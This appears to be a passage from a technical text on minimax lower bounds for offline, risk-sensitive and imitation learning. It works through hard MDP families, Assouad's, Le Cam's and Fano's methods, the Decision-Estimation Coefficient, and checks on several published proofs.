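Assouad's lemma gives a lower bound on expected loss, whereas sample complexity concerns the probability of missing a target. An average loss of 0.003 could come from a learner that loses nothing on 99% of datasets and 0.3 on the rest. But in the ten-state family, no policy can lose more than δ. If a loss never exceeds B and averages at least b, then for any t below b, it is at least t with probability at least (b − t)/(B − t). With B = δ, b = δ/4 and t = δ/8, the loss is at least δ/8 with probability at least 1/7.

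Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, apply this step to learners that care about risk. Where an ordinary learner averages the value V of the next state, theirs uses

$$-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\bigl[e^{-\beta V}\bigr].$$

A positive β gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and a negative β gives extra weight to good ones. As β approaches 0, the formula approaches the ordinary average.

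Each MDP in the family has m decision states, where m is S/4 rounded up. In each decision state, a hidden bit determines which of two actions is better. The better action leads with probability p + α to a state that gives reward 1 forever, and the other does so with probability p. Otherwise, the agent moves to a state that gives no reward. Both actions appear equally rarely in the data. The proof first bounds the learner's expected number of errors, then uses this bound to show that the learner fails.

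1. If N is small enough, neighbours have a KL of at most 1/8, so Pinsker gives a TV of at most 1/4. By Assouad's lemma, every learner gets at least 3m/8 bits wrong in expectation on some instance.
2. Let q be the probability that at least m/8 bits are wrong. The number of wrong bits never exceeds m, so its expectation is at most m/8 + mq. Hence q is at least 1/4.
3. Each wrong bit loses at least 16ε in a state that comes up with probability 1/m. With m/8 wrong bits the loss is at least 2ε, so the learner misses the target ε with probability at least 1/4. (The theorem states 1/8.)

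Step 2 gives a fixed failure probability, so the bound does not show how much more data a learner needs to succeed 99.9% of the time. It lacks the log(1/δ) factor that the single-change proof gives, where δ is the allowed chance of failure.

With x = β/(1 − γ), the resulting bound on N is of order

$$\frac{SC}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{e^{x/2}-e^{-x/2}}{x}\right)^2,$$

where the squared factor tends to 1 as β goes to 0. For γ = 0.9 and β = 1 it makes the bound about 220 times larger. The reason is the choice of p, which in this case is 0.99995. Failures happen about once in 22,000 tries, yet they account for half of the average of $e^{-\beta V}$. A risk-averse learner has to compare two actions by how often they produce an event that the data hardly ever contain.

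(The C in this bound is a variant that caps the optimal policy's share at 1/S before taking the ratio, so it never exceeds the ordinary coverage number.)

Bahrami and colleagues also give an algorithm, but they overstate its guarantee when they describe its dependence on S as optimal. The guarantee contains an extra factor $1/d^\star_{\min}$, where $d^\star_{\min}$ is the fraction of time the optimal policy spends in the state it visits least. That fraction is at most 1/S, so for fixed C the guarantee grows at least as fast as S², while the lower bound grows as S. In the hard family, the optimal policy never visits some states, so the extra factor is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous.

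## Learning from demonstrations

An imitation learner sees N expert trajectories without rewards and outputs a policy. Its loss is the expert's value minus the policy's value. The expert need not be optimal. The trajectories cover what the expert usually does, but the one-step bound in the previous section still left a loss of order S/N from states missing from the data. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves that over H steps this loss can grow to order SH²/N, and that no learner avoids it in the worst case.

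### How one mistake leads to more

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy on the demonstrations to predict the expert's action from the state. If the expert is deterministic and the states are few enough to list, then at each step the policy copies the expert in every state that appears in the data for that step, and acts arbitrarily in the others.

In error compounding, a mistake can lose the learner far more than one step's reward, because it may lead to a state that the expert never visits and for which the learner has no examples. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step, and a mistake forfeits all reward from then on. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^{t−1} and loses H − t + 1. When εH is small, the expected loss is about εH²/2. For ε = 0.01 and H = 20 it is about 2.0, ten times what it would be if each mistake lost only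 its own step's reward. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that a policy with average error rate ε on the expert's own states loses at most the smaller of H and εH².

They also gave a three-state MDP on which a policy with error rate ε loses order εH². This result covers only learners with error rate ε and does not depend on N. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning has zero loss on this MDP after a single demonstration. The example therefore shows that the order-εH² bound on loss cannot be improved for a given error rate. A lower bound for all learners must also show that no learner can get its error rate below some level with N demonstrations.

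### The family and the proof

The hard family has S − 1 live states and one dead state. For each live state and step, the prior draws the expert's action uniformly from the A actions, independently across states and steps. The expert's action gives reward 1 and sends the learner to a state drawn from the initial state distribution. Any other action gives no reward and leads to the dead state, where the learner stays without reward until the episode ends.

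The fixed distribution gives each of S − 2 rare states probability 1/(N + 1), one common state the remaining probability, and the dead state probability zero. The expert therefore never reaches the dead state and always earns a total reward of H.

1. Find what the data reveal. An expert policy that disagrees with some demonstrated action is impossible given the data. All the others make the data equally likely, because the demonstrated states come from the same distribution whoever the expert is. Given the data, the expert's action at an unseen pair of state and step is therefore still uniform over the A actions.
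2. Find the best learner. Where the data show the expert's action, copying it is optimal, since anything else is fatal. Where they do not, every choice is right with probability 1/A.
3. Compute the chance of an unseen state. A state with chance x is missing from all N demonstrations at a given step with probability (1 − x)^N. The expected total chance u of unseen states is therefore at least

$$u\ \ge\ (S-2)\cdot\frac1{N+1}\left(1-\frac1{N+1}\right)^N\ \ge\ \frac{S-2}{e(N+1)}.$$

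4. Follow the learner through an episode. At each step it falls with average probability q = (1 − 1/A)u. The expert's states at different steps are independent draws, so the sets of unseen states are independent too, and the learner still collects a reward at step t with probability (1 − q)^t.
5. Add up the steps. The average loss of the best learner is exactly

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\bigl(1-(1-q)^t\bigr).$$

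If qH ≤ 1, each term is at least 0.63qt, and the sum is at least

$$\frac19\left(1-\frac1A\right)\frac{(S-2)H^2}{N+1}.$$

If qH > 1, the steps in the second half of the episode alone make the loss a constant fraction of H.

The worst-case loss is at least the average loss over the family of hard instances. The proof doesn't need KL divergence or a total variation inequality, because the distribution of the expert's policy given the data is simple enough to write down directly.

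The printed proof is slightly longer. It tracks the first step at which the learner meets an unseen state and counts only meetings in the first half of the episode. It contains two errors, neither of which affects the theorem. One chain of inequalities has a "≥" that should be "≤". One lemma is stated for every learner but holds only for learners that copy the expert wherever they can. For example, a learner that jumps into the dead state at step 1 never meets an unseen state afterwards. Step 2 above fixes this, since copying never hurts in this family.

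### Fifty rare states

With 50 rare states (so S = 52), two actions and H = 20, the family has 2^1020 instances, or about 10³⁰⁷. Given 1,000 demonstrations, each rare state is missing from the data at a given step with probability 37%, so the unseen states have a total probability of about 1.8%. The learner guesses wrong half the time in these states, so it falls with probability 0.92% per step.

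The best learner then loses about 1.8 of the 20 units that the expert earns. At H = 40, it loses about 6.7 of 40. Doubling the horizon multiplies the loss by 3.7 rather than 4, because a learner can fall only once. The published proof gives 0.85 and 3.1 for these losses.

The rare states' probability, 1/(N + 1), is the adjustable parameter here, as the gap was in the bandit. The table shows the effect of varying it for H = 20.

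| Chance of each rare state | Chance that 1,000 demonstrations miss it at a given step | Loss of the best learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% | 0.47 |
| 0.0003 | 74% | 1.13 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 1.82 |
| 0.003 | 5% | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 0.002 |

If the states are too rare, the learner rarely visits them, and if they are too common, the data include them all. The product x(1 − x)^N is largest at x = 1/(N + 1).

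The same maximum gives the upper bound. In any MDP, a state contributes at most 4/(9N) to the unseen probability at each step, so behaviour cloning's expected error rate is at most 4S/(9N). By the result of Ross and Bagnell, its expected loss is at most 4SH²/(9N), or about 9.2 in the example. Behaviour cloning is therefore optimal up to a constant factor for deterministic experts. The number of actions has little effect on either bound.

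### Why the loss falls like 1/N

This bound falls like 1/N, while the bounds for learning from rewards fall like 1/√N. Increasing the number of demonstrations tenfold to 10,000, and making the rare states correspondingly rarer, reduces the loss at H = 20 from 1.8 to 0.19. The same increase in data would reduce a 1/√N loss only to about a third of its value.

Reinforcement learning and imitation learning differ in how much the learner can infer from one observation. A noisy reward gives little information about which action is better, so the designer can give every state a gap of order 1/√N that the learner can't reliably detect, and a wrong choice loses about that much reward. A demonstration shows which action to take, so the learner errs only in states missing from the demonstrations. The total probability of those states is only about S/N, but a mistake in one of them can lose all the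 reward remaining in the episode.

Flipping one bit in Assouad's lemma corresponds to changing the expert's action in one rare state at step 5. The two datasets differ only if some demonstration visits that state at step 5, which happens with probability 63%. The total variation distance between their distributions therefore equals 0.63 (although the KL divergence is infinite), and the learner gets this bit wrong with probability (1 − 0.63)/2, or about 18%.

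Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, express the comparison in sample sizes. Getting within ε of the expert takes on the order of SH²/ε demonstrations, while getting within ε of the optimum by interaction takes H³SA/ε² episodes. For the example with ε = 0.1, these are about 200,000 and 83 million, ignoring constants. They conclude that a good teacher is more useful than a reward signal. However, the two sample sizes are for different targets, and an imitator of a poor expert ends up with a poor policy.

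### Asking the expert

Interactive imitation learning lets the learner act for N episodes and ask the expert what it would have done in each state the learner visits. DAgger, published in 2011, is the best-known algorithm of this kind. It collects the expert's answers on the learner's own trajectories so that the learner can practise recovering from its mistakes.

Letting the learner choose its own actions doesn't help in the hard family. A learner that departs from the expert's action lands in the dead state and sees nothing useful for the rest of the episode. At any step, at most N episodes have avoided the dead state, so the learner misses a rare state with at least the same probability as with N ordinary demonstrations. The learner gets the most information by following the expert throughout, which yields N ordinary demonstrations. The bound SH²/N therefore still holds.

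In practice, a learner can often recover at least partly from a mistake. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure this with a recoverability parameter μ, the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the hard family, μ equals H. For a finite class Π of deterministic policies, DAgger's loss is at most of order μH log|Π|/N, which is linear in H when μ is constant.

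If a wrong action lost only its own reward and did not affect the distribution of the next state, the loss in the example would be 20 × 0.0092, or about 0.18, and it would double if H doubled. This would be true even for behaviour cloning, because mistakes would not change which states the learner visits.

Asking the expert helps in a harder variant, where a ditch replaces the dead state. There are 1,000 actions, and at each step only the expert's action leads from the ditch back to the live states. A mistake now loses the learner at most 2 units if the expert takes over, so μ = 2. But the expert never enters the ditch, so the demonstrations don't show how to leave it, and a guess succeeds one time in a thousand. A learner with demonstrations alone loses about 3.4 of 20 units, almost as much as with a dead state. An interactive learner loses only about 0.7, because it can spend a single episode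 in the ditch, asking for the expert's action at every step, and leave immediately in later episodes.

### When the learner knows the transitions

A learner with an accurate simulator may know all the transition probabilities. The first family then gives no useful lower bound, because the learner can identify the expert's action as the one that doesn't lead to the dead state. A proof for this setting has to use the same transitions in every instance and vary only the hidden rewards that determine the expert's actions.

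In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues did this with states that the learner can never leave. The first state comes from a distribution with S − 1 rare states of chance 1/(N + 1), and at every step the expert's action gives 1 and any other gives 0. A learner that starts in an unseen state has to guess H times. Its average loss is at least

$$H\left(1-\frac1A\right)\frac{S-1}{e(N+1)},$$

which is of order SH/N. With 50 rare states and two actions, this comes to about 0.18 for H = 20 and 0.37 for H = 40.

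The same paper gives an algorithm, MIMIC-MD, whose loss is at most of order SH^{3/2}/N. It copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half of the demonstrations. An expert trajectory passes through some other state with probability of order SH/N, so the second half contains on the order of SH such trajectories. The learner uses them to estimate how often the expert visits each state, and then picks a policy that matches these estimates as closely as possible. A count of SH events has a random error of about √(SH), so the estimated probabilities are off by about √(SH)/N instead of SH/N. Spreading the estimate over S states multiplies the error by √S, and the H steps multiply it by H.

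The 2021 paper proves a lower bound of order H^{3/2}/N, with no factor of S, for any MDP class with at least three states. Together with the earlier lower bound of SH/N, this leaves a gap to MIMIC-MD's upper bound of at most a factor of min(S, √H). With only two states, the rate is H/N up to logarithmic factors.

The proof goes through a different problem, which is to estimate the expert's value.

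1. The learner sees no rewards, so it outputs the same policy whether the reward function is r or 1 − r.
2. If the policy is within ε of the expert under r, its value is at most ε too low. If it is also within ε under 1 − r, its value under r is at most ε too high.
3. The learner knows the transitions and can compute the value of its own policy for any given r. It has therefore estimated the expert's value to within ε.

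Any limit on estimating the expert's value also applies to imitation, with the allowed failure probability doubled. Rajaraman and colleagues construct a family of four-state MDPs in which this estimation is hard.

If the learner knows that the expert is optimal, an accurate imitator still gives an accurate estimate of the expert's value, because no policy can beat the expert. But estimating this value is no longer hard, since anyone who has the transitions and the reward function can compute it without demonstrations. The H^{3/2}/N bound therefore no longer follows. On the four-state family, an algorithm that uses the expert's optimality has a loss of order H/N up to logarithms. For three-state MDPs with rewards only at the last step, the loss is of order 1/N, with only logarithmic dependence on H. When the transitions are unknown, knowing that the expert is optimal doesn't improve the worst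 case, because the expert in the dead-state family is already optimal.

### Experts from a general class

A robot with a camera has too many possible states to list. Foster and colleagues instead let the learner start from any finite class Π of policies that contains the expert. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which picks the policy in Π that makes the demonstrated actions most likely. If the expert is deterministic and the total reward is at most R, then after N demonstrations the learned policy's expected total reward is below the expert's by at most order R log|Π|/N, with no further dependence on the horizon H.

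A short argument gives this rate when all candidates are deterministic. Let p be the probability that a candidate disagrees with the expert somewhere along an expert trajectory. The candidate agrees with all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N, so with high probability the demonstrations rule out every candidate with p much above log|Π|/N. Each remaining candidate matches the expert in all but a fraction p of episodes and loses at most R in each episode where it differs. Because p is defined over whole trajectories, the argument doesn't require multiplying a per-step error rate by H.

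For stochastic policies, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance, which equals 1 − Σ√(PQ) up to a constant factor. The same sum appears in the Bretagnolle–Huber proof. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) restates their inequality for deterministic experts, in which the loss is at most 4R times the squared Hellinger distance between the two trajectory distributions.

With rewards up to 1 per step, R = H and the loss is of order H log|Π|/N. This is consistent with the SH²/N bound because the second factor of H is in log|Π|. The dead-state family allows a separate action for every state at every step, so log|Π| is about SH log A. If the expert had to take the same action in a given state at every step, log|Π| would be about S log A and the rate would be linear in H.

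The learner now has NH chances to see each state instead of N, so the hard family needs rare states that are about H times rarer. If each of the 50 rare states has probability 1/(NH + 1), the best learner loses about 0.1 at H = 20 and 0.19 at H = 40, down from 1.8 and 6.7. The quadratic growth therefore came from having to learn the policy afresh at every step, not from compounding alone.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions on the policy class, interactive learning cannot improve on this version of behaviour cloning, even in benign MDPs. Asking the expert can still help when the policy changes from step to step, as in the ditch example. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where total reward was normalised, the cloned policy's loss did not grow with the horizon.

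### Experts that act at random

If the expert randomises, seeing it act once in a state is no longer enough to learn its policy there. The total variation error in estimating its action probabilities shrinks only like √(A/N). In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues nevertheless showed that copying the observed action frequencies gives an expected loss of at most order SH² log(N)/N.

Their argument replaces the learner with one that is easier to analyse. Averaged over datasets, a learner that plays actions at their observed frequencies gets the same reward as one that copies the action from the first demonstration to visit the state. That action is a fresh draw from the expert's policy, so on average the learner loses nothing until it reaches a state without demonstrations, where the unseen-state calculation applies.

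Foster and colleagues find a different rate for stochastic experts. To come within ε, the learner needs on the order of σ² log|Π|/ε² demonstrations, where σ² is the variance of the expert's total reward. A lower bound of order σ²/ε² nearly matches this. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, treat the faster 1/N rate as specific to tabular problems.

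Another part of the explanation is that the 1/N rate is for the expected loss, in which lucky and unlucky datasets cancel. Take one state and one step, with an expert that goes left with probability 0.6 or 0.4. In some instances left has reward 1, and in others right does. Copying the observed frequency gives an average loss of exactly zero. But suppose the loss must be at most 0.1 in every instance, with a failure probability of at most 0.5%. The demonstrations don't show which action has the reward, so the learner's probability of going left can be neither more than 0.1 below the expert's nor more than 0.1 above it. Each of these fails with probability at most 0.5%, so the learner can tell 0.6 from 0.4 with error at most 1%. By the coin calculation at the start, that takes at least 40 demonstrations, and the number grows like 1/ε² when the allowed loss is ε instead of 0.1.

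If the random choice at the first step decides the reward of the whole episode, σ² is of order H² and the number of demonstrations is of order H²/ε². Foster and colleagues show that this quadratic dependence is unavoidable for stochastic experts, even when they use the same policy at every step. Under a condition similar to recoverability, the dependence for behaviour cloning is linear again.

### How much the learner must interact

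The bounds so far are on the number of demonstrations. Two papers from 2025 also prove lower bounds on the number of interactions a learner needs when it can try actions in the environment without seeing rewards.

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, consider data that may leave out the expert's actions, as a video of a car may not show the driver's hands. They work with discounted linear MDPs with d features, where H = 1/(1 − γ) and W bounds the length of the reward weights. They prove one lower bound for data that includes the expert's actions and another for data that doesn't.

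Even with unlimited expert data, the learner needs on the order of dH²/ε² interactions. The proof uses a two-state MDP in which the data show exactly how much time the expert spends in each state, and so which state is good, but not which action leads there. The learner has to find that action by trial, as in a bandit, which is again hard because the gap between actions is small relative to the noise.

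Even with unlimited interaction, the learner needs on the order of W²H²/ε² expert samples. In this family, the expert spends about 1/2 + ε of its time in the good state and 1/2 − ε in the other, so finding the good state amounts to telling apart two coins with these biases. The rate is 1/ε² even when the expert is deterministic, whereas it would be 1/ε if the learner could see the expert's actions. Moulin and colleagues' algorithm matches the bound on expert samples up to logarithmic factors. Its number of interactions has the right dependence on ε but exceeds the lower bound by a factor of up to d²H^{5/2}.

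Li and colleagues keep the actions visible. Their total reward is at most 1, and σ² is the largest variance of the total reward over policies and reward functions. The hard family has two hidden sign vectors, one for the rewards and one for the transitions. At the first step the learner either settles in its starting state or falls into a state without reward. With N demonstrations and K rounds of interaction, reaching accuracy ε requires

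$$N\gtrsim\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad K\gtrsim\frac{\sigma^2(\log|\mathcal P|)^2\,e^{-N}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the class of candidate transition models.

The factor e^{−N} makes the second bound weaker than it looks. For σ² = 1/4 and ε = 0.005, the first bound requires about 10,000 demonstrations, up to an unspecified constant, and a factor of e^{−10,000} makes the second bound negligible. The theorem has another term for K that decays more slowly in N, but it includes a factor of ε². For fixed σ² and fixed classes of models and rewards, both terms vanish as ε shrinks. Li and colleagues apply the bound to the case where N is much smaller than (log|𝒫|)², which is hard to reconcile with the first bound's requirement on N unless σ² is very small.

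Interaction has a clearer benefit when the learner can represent the expert's values but not its policy. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, assume only that a known class 𝒬 contains the expert's action-value function, which gives the expected total reward from each action if the expert acts afterwards. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert along its own trajectories and chooses the policy one step at a time. It needs on the order of H⁵ log A · log|𝒬|/ε⁴ queries when the total reward is at most 1, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that, under the same assumption, any learner that has only demonstrations needs more of them as the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class grows. The proof again averages over a family of instances and reuses the rare states from the 2020 construction.

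This does not conflict with the result that asking the expert is useless in the dead-state family. There, only the expert's action has any value, so the value function determines the policy and 𝒬 has to be as large as the set of policies. The advantage appears when several actions are equally good and the expert chooses among them by some complicated rule, which a learner that knows the values can ignore.

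*Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) also uses rare states to prove a lower bound, for learners that must imitate each of several experts from fixed demonstrations. With two experts, the states are divided into a common block and a private block for each expert. Expert ℓ enters the common block with probability $p_\ell$ and its own private block otherwise, and a mistake in the common block counts towards that expert's loss with weight $p_\ell$. In each private block, the expert that never visits has the opposite policy to the expert that does, so a learner that used the visiting expert's data to imitate the other expert there would be wrong in every state.

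## Choosing the method and checking the proof

Most of the proofs so far compare instances two at a time and add up the results. A few, such as the proof of the offline bound by Rashidinejad and colleagues, test many instances at once. The choice between the two methods depends on how the loss behaves and on whether the result should bound the average loss or the probability of failure.

### Two points, many points or many bits

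Le Cam's two-point method needs two instances, with data distributions P and Q, such that any output's losses under the two add up to at least 2Δ. P and Q overlap by 1 − TV, and on the overlap the learner cannot do well under both, so its loss averaged over the two instances is at least Δ(1 − TV). The method is enough when a single number is unknown, as with the coin. With the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, it also gives the factor log(1/δ) for a learner that may fail with probability at most δ. However, one pair accounts for only one mistake, and the method never proves an average failure rate above 1/2, since a learner can always guess between the two instances.

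Fano's method draws one of J instances uniformly at random and requires that no output has a loss below Δ on more than one of them. Let I be the mutual information between the instance and the data, which is the average KL from each instance's data distribution to the average of all J. Every learner then loses at least Δ with probability at least

$$1-\frac{I+\log 2}{\log J}.$$

Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the probability of failure that can come close to 1 when the number of hypotheses J is large, whereas Assouad's lemma bounds an average. Fano's inequality does not give the factor log(1/δ), because the information it requires never exceeds log J, however small δ is.

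In the ten-coin example, when misjudging any one coin counts as failure, Assouad's lemma proves only that the failure rate is at least 25%. The true rate is about 97%. In Fano's method, J is 1,024 and I is at most 10 × 400 × 2ε² = 1.25 for ε = 0.0125, so the failure rate is at least 72%.

The choice of family still affects the bound. With d coins, the number of tosses per coin needed to get all of them right grows like log d, but applying Fano's method to all $2^d$ strings gives a lower bound that levels off as d grows. A smaller family gives a better bound once there are more than about 60 coins. In its reference model all coins lean towards heads, and each of its d instances changes one coin to lean towards tails. The information is then at most 8ε² times the number of tosses per coin, and it has to be of order log d, so the bound on tosses also grows like log d.

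Assouad's lemma is still the best choice when each unknown bit contributes separately to the loss. Fano's method can also handle such losses, but it gives a smaller constant and requires a minimum number of states, as in the offline bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues.

### Why one reference is not enough for linear bandits

Dylan Foster and co-authors proposed a general measure of the difficulty of interactive learning in 2021, the Decision-Estimation Coefficient (DEC). It describes a game around a fixed reference model $\bar M$. The learner commits to a distribution q over the policies it will try and a distribution p over the policy it will output. An adversary then picks a model M that looks almost the same as the reference under q, and the learner pays its expected loss under M:

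$$\mathrm{dec}_\eta(\bar M)=\inf_{p,q}\ \sup_{M}\Bigl\{\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\,L(M,\pi)\ :\ \mathbb E_{\pi\sim q}\,H^2\bigl(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\bigr)\le\eta^2\Bigr\}.$$

Here M(π) is the distribution of what the learner sees in one round when it plays π, and H² is the squared Hellinger distance, 1 − Σ√(PQ).

Suppose an algorithm runs on the reference model for T rounds. Let q be the average distribution of its choices over the rounds and p the distribution of its output. By the definition of the DEC, there is a model M on which p does badly and whose average squared Hellinger distance from the reference under q is at most η². Chen, Foster and colleagues show that the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of the full history under the two models is at most 7T times this average. If η is a small multiple of 1/√T, the algorithm therefore behaves similarly on both models, and on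 M it loses at least a constant fraction of the DEC. The shorter bandit proof, which improves the arm that the learner pulls least, is a special case.

Now take the linear bandit on the unit ball, with d unknown weights θ and noise of variance 1.

1. Let every reward in the reference have mean zero. Whatever q is, the squared entries of an action add up to at most 1, so along some coordinate their average is at most 1/d.
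2. The adversary puts all of θ on that coordinate, with length t. The squared Hellinger distance per round is at most t²/(8d), so t can be as large as η√(8d).
3. The adversary chooses the sign of θ so that the learner's output earns nothing on average. The loss is then at least t.
4. The learner can hold its loss to this order by trying the d unit vectors equally often. With η = 1/√T the loss is of order √(d/T), so reaching accuracy ε takes about d/ε² rounds.

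The true number is of order d²/ε². The adversary in this game has to find one model that the learner cannot distinguish from the reference, but a learner can rule out the reference without identifying the true model. In the hard family for the unit ball, every entry of θ is ±½√(d/T). If the learner tries the coordinates equally often, the KL between θ = 0 and any member of the family is d/8. This is 2.5 for d = 20, and as d grows the learner can easily rule out the reference. The KL for flipping a single sign is only 1/2 for every d, so the learner remains unsure about each of the d signs, and the losses from wrong signs add up.

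The DEC also gives an upper bound, with $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal F|/T}$ in place of $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a class of $|\mathcal F|$ models. For linear bandits, the logarithm is of order $d$ once the class is discretised, so the upper bound has the right rate and the lower bound is too small by a factor of $d$. For some other classes, the lower bound is tight instead.

### One theorem behind all of them

Chen, Foster and colleagues derive all of these methods from what they call the interactive Fano method. Fix an algorithm, a prior on instances and a target loss Δ, and let X be the whole history together with the output. Choose any reference distribution Q for X. Define two chances of success:

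- s is the chance that the loss is below Δ when the instance M comes from the prior and X comes from running the algorithm on M.
- s₀ is the chance that the loss is below Δ when X comes from Q instead, independently of M. The authors call this X "ghost data".

Reducing data to a yes-or-no answer cannot increase a divergence. Applied to the question "is the loss below Δ?", this gives

$$\mathbb E_{M}\,D(P_M,Q)\ \ge\ D\bigl(\text{coin with chance }s,\ \text{coin with chance }s_0\bigr).$$

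The divergence D can be KL in either order, TV, squared Hellinger or any other f-divergence, and the classical methods correspond to different choices of D. If the left side is small, s cannot be much larger than s₀, and a learner without real data rarely succeeds.

| Method | Prior | Reference Q | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Cam | Two instances, equally likely | Their average | TV |
| Assouad | All strings, equally likely, one bit at a time | Average of the two mixtures for that bit | TV |
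| Fano | Many instances, equally likely | Their average | KL |
| DEC | One instance, chosen after the algorithm | The reference model's history | Squared Hellinger |

For Le Cam's method this route gives Δ(1 − TV)/2, half of the direct bound, because it only counts whether the loss reaches Δ.

The choice of Q affects the lower bound for a bandit. Suppose there are ten arms and 10,000 rounds, one arm is better by a gap of ε, and the learner names an arm at the end. The classical Fano method uses the KL from each instance to the average, which is usually bounded using the number of times the learner pulls the good arm in that instance. The learner might pull it every round, so this bounds the information only by 10,000 × 2ε², and the method can rule out reliable identification only for gaps up to about 0.005. Now let Q be the distribution of the history in the reference bandit, and put Q first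 in the KL. Pulls in the reference bandit add up to 10,000 across the ten arms, so the KL averaged over the ten instances is 1,000 × 2ε². When the data come from Q, the learner names the right arm with average probability 1/10, and succeeding half the time on the real instances would require an average KL of at least 0.368. With a gap of 0.0135, every learner therefore names the wrong arm more than half the time on average over the ten instances. In general, with A arms and T rounds, the classical method gives a regret lower bound of order √(T log A), while using the reference bandit gives the correct order, √(AT).

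For linear bandits, Chen, Foster and colleagues recover the correct rate by bounding the mutual information that any T-round algorithm can collect. They take that bound from a 2023 analysis by Rajaraman and co-authors, which tracks the information round by round.

### What the unified theory leaves open

The same paper adds the fractional covering number N(Δ), which measures how hard it is to guess a good policy without data. It is the inverse of the probability that a policy drawn from a fixed distribution p is within Δ of the optimum, for the best p and the worst instance. For A arms, N(Δ) is at most A, and for d-dimensional linear bandits its logarithm is at least of order d. With Gaussian rewards whose means lie between 0 and 1, a learner needs at least log N(2Δ) − 2 rounds, and about N(Δ/2)/Δ² rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

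A learner can therefore solve a structured bandit problem in finitely many rounds exactly when N(Δ) is finite for every Δ, but the two bounds are exponentially far apart. Chen, Foster and colleagues narrow the gap by combining the two complexity measures. For convex classes, which contain every mixture of their members, the number of rounds lies between the larger of the two measures and their product. For linear bandits, this range is d/ε² to d²/ε². Showing that d²/ε² is correct requires Assouad's lemma or the mutual-information argument.

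When the class is not convex, the upper bound uses the DEC of all mixtures, which can be far larger than the DEC of the class itself. The bound cannot simply drop the mixtures, because for one class of partially observed MDPs no upper bound polynomial in the original DEC and the logarithm of the number of policies holds. The class of tabular MDPs is not convex either. If a coin toss before each episode picks one of two MDPs, the early steps of the episode carry information about the coin, so the process is no longer an MDP for a learner that cannot see the toss.

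The monograph by Chen and colleagues gives a similar picture from the tabular side. Sharp and complete results exist only in relatively basic settings.

### Transitions that change every episode

Mixtures of this kind are also studied as a learning problem in their own right. In *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), an adversary chooses new transition probabilities for every episode. The learner competes with the best fixed policy, which may depend on everything seen so far in the episode. With S states and A actions at each of H steps, their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{(SA)^HK}$ over K episodes, up to logarithmic factors. They also state a lower bound of $\sqrt{(SA)^HK}/128$ for K above $4(SA)^H\log K$. With two states, two actions and ten steps, that condition requires about 76 million episodes. Below the threshold, the regret is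 proportional to K up to logarithmic factors.

Each instance in the hard family has one hidden deterministic policy. In each episode, the adversary draws a random sequence of states and sets the transitions so that following the hidden policy produces that sequence. Averaged over the draws, every sequence of states is equally likely whatever the learner does. The learner therefore gets information about the hidden policy only from the final loss, which is 1 with probability 1/2 − ε if all H actions matched the hidden policy and with probability 1/2 otherwise.

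Wang, Ji and colleagues put one bit on each of the $S^H$ state sequences. Assouad's lemma then gives a lower bound of √(S^H K). To include the number of actions in the bound, they use a form of Fano's inequality that involves the capacity of the channel from the hidden policy to the data.

This second part cannot work for all S and A with the family as described, because a learner can find the hidden policy one step at a time, for example when H = 2.

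1. Play at random. The correct first action then has an average advantage of ε/A, since the second action is right one time in A. Finding it for all S first states takes about SA³/ε² episodes.
2. Play the correct first action and search for the second one. There are S² pairs of states with A candidates each, which takes about S²A/ε² episodes.

The stated rate corresponds to S²A²/ε² episodes. With 10,000 states and 100 actions, the two stages take about 2 × 10¹⁰/ε² episodes instead of 10¹²/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. Because of the constant 1/128, the conflict with the theorem appears only when S and A are much larger than in this example, with S much larger than A. In that range the family supports a rate of about √(S²AK). The upper bound is unaffected, the objection does not apply when there are at least as many actions as states, and a different family might still give the full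 rate.

A good first test of any hard family is to look for a simple strategy that finds the answer faster than the bound allows. If one exists, some step of the proof treats dependent unknowns as independent.

### Checking the instances

The action named as best in the proof must be optimal in every instance, including those at the edges of the family. The tree construction of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues would fail this test if its rewards began at once. In the example with 30 steps and a gap of 0.0089, a learner that left the waiting state immediately would earn 26 × 1/2 = 13 on average, while one that waited to take a hidden action at the last arrival step would earn 17 × 0.5089, or about 8.7. The learner that left immediately would then have negative regret, about −4.3 per episode, which is a sign of this mistake. To check for it, it is enough to compare the values of the named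 policy and its strongest alternative at the smallest and largest gaps.

Two neighbouring MDPs should give positive probability to the same outcomes. Suppose an arm never gives reward 1 in the reference and does so with probability 0.01 in the instance. The KL from the reference to the instance is then about 0.01 per pull, fifty times what it would be for a gap of 0.01 around 1/2, and the KL in the other direction is infinite. Signs of this mistake are a sample size that grows like 1/ε where 1/ε² was expected, or a proof that computes the finite KL and then uses the infinite one. A proof can still work when an outcome is impossible under one of the MDPs if it bounds the TV directly, as the imitation and linear-value proofs do.

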